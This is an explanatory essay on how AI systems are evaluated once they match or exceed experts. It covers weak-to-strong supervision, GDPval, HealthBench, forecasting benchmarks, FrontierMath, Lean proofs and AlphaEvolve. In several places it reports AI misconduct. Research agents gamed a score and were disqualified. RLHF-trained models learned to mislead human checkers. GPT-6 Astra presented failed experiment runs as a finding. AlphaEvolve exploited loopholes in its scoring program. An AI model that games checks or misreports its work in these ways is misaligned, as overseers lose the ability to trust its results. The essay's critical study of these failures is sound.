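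All three tasks had yes/no labels. The agents developed their methods on chat preferences, where a model predicts which of two responses people prefer. Wen and colleagues held out the other two tasks, checking maths answers and checking code, to test whether the methods would transfer. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another drawn from different or harder material. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a PGR.

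Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents somewhat because they could invent methods, while the researchers only tuned existing ones. Giving the agents different starting points mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

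Several of the agents' methods estimate which weak labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, models how the teacher's error rate varies from question to question and combines this with the strong model's own predictions. It then trains the student on the corrected labels and repeats the process using the trained student's predictions.

| Method | Chat preferences | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
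| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | | |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method tested for transfer | | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for maths and code but didn't change the methods themselves. The second method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, and these were much worse on code than on maths.

They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat responses people found helpful. The score improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own opinions well enough, because they tried only one simple way of asking for them. A single attempt isn't enough to conclude that the methods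 fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they work.

The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and the researchers disqualified those entries. Honest entries can be misleading too, because the agents had unlimited submissions and chose their methods by test score. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this meant the test set was no longer a real test. A method that wins after hundreds of hours of such selection may owe part of its score to quirks of the data and the two models. The drop from 0.97 to 0.47 on code fits this explanation, though code may also be harder for the student.

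This kind of overfitting can be avoided. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on new kinds of test data and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Even if nobody could game the score, the agents would still depend on ground truth. Each PGR came from comparing their predictions with hidden correct labels, so they learned a lot about those labels from hundreds of hours of feedback. On a task where no one has the answers, they would need a substitute to optimise. If they optimised agreement with the weak labels, they would end up with a student that copies its teacher. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research as a whole has this problem, because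 it has to rely on proxies for alignment, and agents that optimise those proxies may produce systematic errors that people don't notice.

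## Professional work compared with an expert's version

Most professional work has no correct label to score a model against. Two good lawyers will draft different contracts for the same client, and neither contract is the right answer. An evaluator can still put one expert's version next to a model's and ask another expert which is better, so the model's version can surpass the expert's. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, uses this method for 44 occupations.

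### Summaries that people preferred to the reference

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of comparison several years earlier. Its references were the short summaries that many Reddit users add to their own posts. People preferred the summaries of a model trained only to imitate these references over the references themselves 43% of the time. For a model a tenth of the size, trained on people's choices between summaries, the figure was 61%.

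Longer summaries have an advantage because they can include more. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred summaries from a larger version of the second model to those written by Reddit users about 65% of the time. Reddit users write these summaries casually, though, so they weren't especially strong references.

In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022), Goyal, Li and Durrett compared three kinds of model on news articles, including models trained on thousands of reference summaries and GPT-3, which had only a written instruction. GPT-3 scored well below the best of the trained models on ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, but people preferred GPT-3's summaries. Reference-free metrics were unreliable too, so removing the reference from the automatic score wouldn't have fixed the ranking.

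### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. It selected about five occupations per sector with high total wages and mostly digital work. It recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, accepting fewer than one applicant in ten.

Each expert turned a piece of real work into a task, made up of a request, usually with files attached, and the expert's finished deliverable, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. At least three people reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks, and the experts revised the tasks in response.

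OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its first results. A grader from the same occupation reads the request and the attached files, then ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables. This takes an average of 109 minutes the first time a grader sees a task. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task.

The grading wasn't perfectly blind because the researchers removed model names from filenames but didn't change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders who recognised work as AI-generated might have marked it up or down, and we can't tell which from the scores.

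### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the expert's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same pair of deliverables,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time on this measure, compared with roughly 50% for random verdicts. If there are no ties, one deliverable is always truly better, and each grader independently picks it with probability a, then two graders agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and 71% agreement implies that a is about 82%. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only 82% of the verdicts. Taking the majority verdict of three graders on each task would raise this to 92%, but averaging their verdicts would leave it at 82%.

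This calculation is rough, because two experienced professionals may want different things from the same report without either being wrong. Agreement was also highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to distinguish from an expert's, so graders are probably less reliable on the stronger models that matter now.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than human graders agreed with each other, and it did worse when grading the strongest OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. The grader also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python. The researchers still recommend human grading.

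### From 48% to 85%

In the 2025 results, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest of the seven models tested. GPT-5's win rate was 39.0%, o3's was 35.2% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. By April 2026 the scores were much higher, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Wins or ties against the expert |
|---|---|
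| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The top few models are hard to rank. On 220 tasks, a score near 85% has a standard error of up to 2.4 points, which is larger than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Both Pro versions, which OpenAI designed for harder questions, scored slightly lower than the ordinary versions.

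Counting ties as successes also brings back a ceiling. A model that submitted a copy of the expert's work would tie every time and score 100%, the same as a model that always did better. If only wins counted, the copy would score zero. The public leaderboard reports both measures, and Epoch AI shows wins alone by default. The share of ties also affects the conversion of scores to Elo ratings, which usually count a tie as half a win. GPT-5.5's 84.9% implies a lead of 300 points over the experts if it includes no ties, but 214 points if ties made up 15% of all comparisons.

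OpenAI didn't include a GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes. OpenAI still uses the benchmark in economic research. Its *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examined whether business departments used its best models more when those models had improved more at the departments' kind of work. Across 19 departments, the correlation between GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval and growth in use was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation this strong would occur by chance about 15% of the time, so it is weak evidence that GDPval predicts usefulness.

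### When doctors could no longer improve the answer

Another way to compare a model with experts is to let the experts edit its work. If they can't improve it, they probably can't supply a better reference either. Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with doctors in *HealthBench* (2025), a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. Doctors had written criteria for each conversation, with points for what a good answer should include and deductions for what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checked answers against these criteria.

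Some doctors wrote their own answers without AI, while others could edit models' answers. The same criteria applied to every answer, so the doctors' scores served as a baseline that models could exceed. Doctors working without AI scored lower than the models. On average, doctors' edits improved answers from models available in September 2024, but not answers from April 2025 models.

The comparison with unaided doctors is weaker evidence than the editing result. Scoring against a list of criteria favors long, thorough answers, and doctors don't normally write to patients that way. The editing result is less affected by this because the doctors started from a long answer and only had to correct it or add to it. But if a doctor removed a misleading sentence that no criterion mentioned, that edit would not have raised the score.

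### When the opponent is too weak

A win rate against a fixed opponent becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. The table converts win rates to Elo leads, ignoring ties, and shows how many of GDPval's 220 tasks a model would lose at each win rate.

| Win rate | Elo lead over the opponent | Expected losses in 220 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 110 |
| 85% | 301 | 33 |
| 97% | 604 | 7 |
| 99% | 798 | 2 |

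The last two models look almost equal, but they are 194 Elo points apart. If the ratings are accurate, the better model would beat the other in about 75% of direct comparisons. Against the human opponent, its advantage shows up only as about five fewer losses, a difference that a few careless verdicts could hide.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval has no upper limit because they could replace the human work with output from increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis does something similar in its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, where models attempt the 220 public tasks and receive Elo ratings based on blind comparisons between pairs of deliverables. On a later version of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. A ten-point lead implies winning 51% of direct comparisons, so the top three are practically level.

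Comparing models only with each other solves the saturation problem but doesn't measure them against human work. We can't infer from a rating of 1866 how often a model beats a professional unless professionals' deliverables are in the same pool.

The choice of opponent also affects which models an evaluator can tell apart. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an opponent so strong that two models lose every comparison and both get a win rate of zero, even if one is clearly better.

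Xu and colleagues tested this with 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. The site ranks models using votes on many different pairs. The researchers made new rankings using only the votes that involved one fixed opponent, and repeated this for ten opponents. Agreement with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order. Comparisons with a fixed opponent generally produced better rankings of models close to that opponent's level.

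The opponent with the lowest agreement was a preview version of GPT-4, which is also the standard opponent on AlpacaEval. A ranking based on one opponent uses far fewer votes, so it inevitably loses some accuracy. However, a shortage of votes doesn't explain the preview model's poor result, because it had taken part in more votes than any of the other nine opponents.

Xu and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing an opponent when an LLM judge replaces human voters. They ranked 46 models on AlpacaEval against each of 20 opponents. For models whose scores were within two points of each other, τ averaged no more than 0.14, whether the opponents were strong or weak. Another test, WildBench, averages results against three opponents. Its τ on such close pairs was 0.46, while none of the three opponents alone gave a τ above 0. The improvement looks promising, but it rests on only 11 close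 pairs, eight of them ordered correctly, and it took three times as many comparisons. On AlpacaEval, mixing opponents without increasing the number of comparisons brought no consistent improvement.

### Beating one expert

Each GDPval task has a deliverable from one expert, who had a limited amount of time. Professionals often do better work after a colleague has reviewed it, and an important client might get the best of several drafts. Elo's assumptions can be extended to contests with more than two entrants. If a model beats one expert with odds of s to 1, its chance of producing the best work in a field with k equally good experts is

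s / (s + k).

A model that beats a single expert 85% of the time has s = 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. It would beat the best of five experts 53% of the time and the best of ten 36% of the time. Real experts differ in ability, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how quickly the win rate falls against a stronger standard.

Beating an expert's version also differs from meeting an employer's standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on regular work at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored the output against the criteria they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, and their output on every task would have needed revision or been rejected.

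In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style. It had done better on a simpler charting task, which Hong and colleagues removed from the evaluation because the model usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the employee standard.

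The contrast with GDPval arises partly because Epoch's tasks require a model to find the relevant context, but GDPval's requests spell everything out. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut those requests to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The standards also differ. In GDPval, a deliverable can beat another even if both need revision, while Epoch's criteria describe what it expects of employees, who may not meet them all in a first draft.

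This difference affects estimates of how much time AI saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an expert who tries a model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time,

where w is the model's win rate. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, this comes to about 360 minutes, compared with 404 for an expert working alone. At a win rate of 85% and the same review time, it would fall to about 174 minutes. But the formula uses w as the chance that the work is good enough to use. That could be too low, because some losing work is perfectly usable, or too high, if work that beats an expert's still needs correcting.

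### Polish and faults that graders miss

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the comparisons GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 3% of its losing deliverables catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and another 26% unfit for use. In 23% of the ratings, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the original expert's. The remaining half or so were acceptable but weaker than the expert's version. A win rate counts all of these equally as losses, although a dangerous diagnosis does far more harm than a dull presentation.

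Appearance can also affect graders' judgments. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and GPT-5 was more accurate, but Claude had the higher overall score. *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, an article in The Decoder, reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 45% on Excel files, while both models did much worse on plain text. The article suggests that neat formatting sways graders even when the content is no better. The breakdown by file type can't establish this, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

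One of OpenAI's experiments gives better evidence that presentation matters. The researchers gave GPT-5 a longer prompt, mostly about checking how its files looked. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. Graders were right to care about appearance, since a client would too. But the model probably didn't become much better at law or accounting, and a grader who can't check every figure may rely too much on appearance.

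Training can make this worse by rewarding a model for whatever persuades people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to produce responses people approve of. People usually had three to ten minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems.

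Other researchers who later reviewed the code reported serious bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. This casts doubt on the size of the effect and on whether ordinary training causes it. GDPval's graders also spend much longer on each comparison than Wen and colleagues' participants did, but they are checking work that takes an expert most of a day to produce.

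## Forecasts and proofs: scoring without an expert's answer

In forecasting and mathematics, an evaluator can measure performance beyond that of the best experts without asking them for an answer. The evaluator can check a forecast against what happened, or check whether a proof is valid, regardless of who produced it.

### Scoring a forecast by the event

The Brier score, a standard way to grade a yes/no forecast, is

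(p − y)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose an event really has a 90% chance of happening. One forecaster says 0.9 and the crowd says 0.7.

| Forecast | Score if it happens (90%) | Score if it doesn't (10%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Crowd, 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

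If the true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best by stating the probability they believe.

Similarity scoring would reverse the ranking. Measured by squared distance from the crowd's 0.7, the better forecaster scores 0.04 and the crowd gets a perfect 0. Evaluators are tempted to score this way anyway because a crowd forecast is available immediately, while the event may be months away. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, used the crowd's forecast as its gold standard for questions whose outcome wasn't known yet. A system could match that standard without any forecasting skill by looking up the crowd's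 forecast.

Outcome scoring needs many questions. In the example, the crowd gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's expected lead would reach two standard errors after about 36 independent questions like this one. If the crowd had said 0.85, it would take nearly 600.

Forecasters also have to answer the same questions, because a score is meaningful only when compared with other people's scores on those questions. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive.

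### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI bots with people in this way since 2024. It recruits professional forecasters, or Pros, from users with excellent records on the site. In spring 2026, ten Pros forecast 99 questions that the bots also answered. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose ten bots for the bot team based on their results on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts on each question into one, using the median for yes/no questions.

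When an event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability).

If the Pros said 80%, the bots said 72% and the event happens, the bots score −10.5. A score of zero is a tie, and the bots can score higher. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for each season.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
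| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The improvement since spring wasn't significant either.

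Individual Pros did better than this near-tie suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard, down from nine in the spring. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer contest and AI agents held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, and AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before.

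The two results are compatible. The Cup ranks individual entrants, and the winner has usually been lucky as well as skilled. Metaculus's own comparison is between teams, which averages out some of the luck, and its Pros are a more select group than the Cup's human entrants.

### Bots that copy the crowd

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants on its main leaderboard are allowed to see the market's forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report that the best language model in October 2025 was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

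On the market questions, however, GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated the market forecasts in its prompt. Its answers correlated with those forecasts at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Newer models that copied less ranked lower. Outcome scoring had worked correctly, since the market's forecasts were accurate, but GPT-4.5's score measured the market's skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and one from the company Cassi ranked above them on market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that nobody has checked whether these systems also rely on market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* also points out that the human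 forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison with these old forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and has planned a new round for autumn 2026.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, Dominus (2026) calculated what an entrant would score by copying the market price in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an entrant who always answers 50% gets 50.

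| Forecaster, on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, submitted unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Seeing the price helped the models greatly, but copying it exactly would have helped them more. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than copying the price would have.

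Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day forecasts were due. This is a harder standard, because the price in the prompt was ten days older. Of these sets, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and they improved on it. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, better than the market's 0.100. Paleka and colleagues propose scoring every system by how much it outperforms the crowd, so a system that copies the crowd perfectly scores zero.

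### Slow answers and questions that move together

Scoring forecasts against real events is slow. ForecastBench keeps a new model off its main leaderboard for 50 days because earlier results are too unreliable, and a newer model may have replaced it by then.

A large set of questions can also contain less information than it seems to. Suppose the answers to 100 questions are all yes if party A wins an election and all no if party B wins, and each party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25 whatever happens. If a second forecaster says 90% throughout and a third says 10%, one of those two will score 0.01 and the other 0.81.

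The two gamblers have an expected score of 0.41, much worse than the honest forecaster's, but one of them always finishes first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who aimed to "maximize my probability of winning" rather than to get each question right. They found no clear evidence that AI systems do this deliberately. But among many overconfident systems, a few will be right by luck and reach the top of the table. Testing over several separate periods helps, because the same gamble is unlikely to succeed every time.

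Scoring forecasts also requires a record of what happened. In earlier work by Paleka and others, a search-based AI system that settled questions automatically got 1% to 5% of them wrong. Like a mistake in an answer key, a wrongly recorded outcome penalises the forecaster who was right.

### Testing on the past

Backtesting avoids the wait for events to happen. The evaluator picks a past date, gives a system only information from before that date, and asks about events that have since happened. The difficulty is keeping the outcomes from the system.

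The choice of questions in a backtest can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If it appears in a 2025 backtest, the answer can't be yes, because a yes couldn't be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had settled early in this way. In another, at least 10% were trivial to answer with the knowledge that they had been settled by the test date.

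Search engines leak outcomes too. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if the pages were old, the search engine ranked them using newer information.

The model may also have read about the event in training. A vague memory is enough to distort the score, as Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show. They model a leak as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome:

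p = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w runs from 0 for no memory of the outcome to 1 for a perfect one. The Brier score then shrinks to (1 − w)² of its honest value. If the honest forecast is 0.6 and the event happened, the honest score is 0.16. A model that is pulled halfway says 0.8 and scores 0.04, so half the memory removes three quarters of the error.

Evaluators usually look for leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie applied a similar check to five leading models, using only events at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, which none could have memorised. Four of the five still failed. They did better on the earlier of these events because their knowledge was fresher, so the check can't separate fresh knowledge from a leak.

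A sudden jump in error at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak, because general knowledge should fade gradually with time, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. This test requires knowing the cutoff, and developers' stated dates aren't always reliable. An alternative is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen any of the outcomes.

### Questions that never resolve

An event can't serve as the standard for a forecast if nobody will observe it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, discusses conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. If they lose, there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

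Causal questions are harder still. The Democrats might win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after their victory wouldn't show that they caused it. Observing the cause directly would require running history twice. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. We don't yet know whether skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world.

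The most consequential forecasts often concern events decades away. Evaluators can check whether a system's answers to such questions are consistent with one another, but not yet whether they are accurate. A good record on short-term questions is some evidence of accuracy, but it may not transfer to every subject. Alexander reports that people and AI systems with excellent forecasting records have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one by November.

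### Mathematics with known answers

Mathematicians can also score AI without an expert's judgment, but the most common kind of test still needs an expert's answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of very hard original problems, each with a definite answer such as a whole number or a formula. The model submits a short program that returns the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days.

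The FrontierMath answer key, like the others, contained mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7.

Models have now solved almost all of Tier 4. Earlier in 2026 the record was 38%, held by GPT-5.4 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98%. Epoch corrected or removed the 19 faulty problems between the two results, so the scores aren't directly comparable, and part of the rise may come from the corrections.

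OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, along with their solutions. That access could have inflated its models' scores, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results showed no sign of this. The model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the other 20, a difference that chance could explain.

A score of 98% leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Epoch could add harder problems, but someone would have to solve each one first, so the test is limited to problems its writers can solve.

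### Open problems

An open problem has no known answer to match. According to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved one from a separate collection that Epoch keeps. The problem was about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, checked and confirmed the solution.

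Judging a proof is usually easier than finding one, so an expert can confirm a result that no expert had produced. But checking takes time, and long proofs can hide subtle gaps. In First Proof, a test of research-level math, the best model got "six or seven" of the ten problems in the second batch basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. As that inexact count suggests, it isn't always clear whether a written proof is good enough.

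### How a proof checker works

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, removes this uncertainty. A Lean file contains a theorem in exact formal notation, followed by a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier theorems by a fixed set of rules. Lean rejects the proof if any step fails, so readers have to trust the kernel and the axioms but not the proof's author. The kernel doesn't compare the proof with a known one, so a valid proof passes even if no mathematician would have thought of it.

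In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, used Lean to settle a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sothanaphan explains the result in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!,

where 5!, for example, means 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. One case is a = 5, b = 7 and n = 10. The first product is 604,800 and the second is 7,257,600, exactly 12 times as large. Here a + b exceeds n by 2. The theorem states that there are infinitely many such triples in which this excess is roughly proportional to the logarithm of n, and in which a and b are both sizeable fractions of n but not too close to it.

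The conditions at the end are essential. Suppose the formal statement had required only that a and b be at least some fraction of n, and that the excess be at least a multiple of log n. Then a = b = n would always work, because both products would be n! × n!. Lean would accept a very short, correct proof of that version, but it wouldn't answer the question Erdős had in mind.

Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is quick for a question about factorials but much harder when the statement depends on pages of new definitions, any of which could be subtly wrong. A reader should also check that the file adds no axioms of its own and leaves no gaps in the proof. Lean accepts files with added axioms or gaps, but it reports them.

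The certificate can't show that a result matters either, because Lean applies the same check to a trivial fact and a major theorem. Sothanaphan notes that the proof's overall strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance. That comparison helps readers judge how new the proof is, but making it requires knowledge of the field.

A certificate also does not mean that people understand the proof. Aristotle's output was Lean code, which is hard to read, and Sothanaphan translated it into ordinary mathematics. Without a translation, mathematicians would know that the theorem is true but might not learn a method they could use elsewhere.

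### When a program scores each attempt

Some problems call for a good construction instead of a proof. The kissing problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, with coins on a table, the answer is six. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, but finding an arrangement with a certain number of spheres shows that at least that many fit.

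*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for such constructions. A language model writes a program that produces an arrangement, and a scoring program checks that the arrangement is valid and counts its spheres. The system keeps the best programs and repeatedly prompts the language model to improve them. In 11 dimensions, it found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record.

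The old record of 592 was only a baseline. If it had been the answer in an answer key, 593 would have been marked wrong. The only limit on the score is the true maximum, and we can't tell from the score how far away that maximum is.

The evaluation then depends on the scoring program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, tried on 67 problems, sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem, for example when the program tested a condition only at selected points although it should hold everywhere.

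For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the scoring program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at all eleven points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. Rounding creates similar loopholes. If the program tolerates tiny overlaps between spheres, the search may find an arrangement that fits an extra sphere only because many spheres overlap slightly.

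A rare flaw is more dangerous here than in an exam. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits it, a search through 100,000 candidates will find about ten. These may get the highest scores, and the system would then keep them and build on them.

Exact arithmetic closes some of the loopholes. For the kissing problem, Novikov and colleagues described each arrangement by points with whole-number coordinates. An arrangement is valid if no two points are closer together than the farthest point is from the centre, which a computer can check without rounding. For problems that need approximations, researchers can run a fast, rough check during the search and a slower, stricter one on the best results.

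## Evaluating answers when nobody has the key

Some questions have no reference answer, no outcome that will be known in time, and no program that can check a solution. Examples include a forecast about 2060 and a diagnosis that no single doctor can confirm because it spans several specialties. An evaluator may still have other models' answers to the same question, the model's own answers to related questions, or specialists who know part of the subject. Each can provide some evidence about accuracy, though usually less than an answer key would.

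### Credit for predicting other answers

Economists developed peer prediction to get honest answers from people when nobody could check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models. The idea is that an honest, informative answer makes other models' answers easier to guess.

1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
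2. A separate language model estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give the answer it gave.
3. It then reads the answer of another participant (the source) and makes the estimate again.
4. The source earns credit if its answer raised the estimate and loses credit if its answer lowered it.
5. The process repeats with every participant in each role, and the credits add up to a score.

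The paper's name for the separate model is the expert, but it can be very weak, so "predictor" describes it better. The credit in each round is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Suppose the predictor starts with a probability of 25%. A source that raises this to 50% scores ln 2, or 0.69. An evasive answer that leaves it at 25% scores 0, and a misleading one that lowers it to 10% scores −0.92. The scoring does not require knowing which answer is right.

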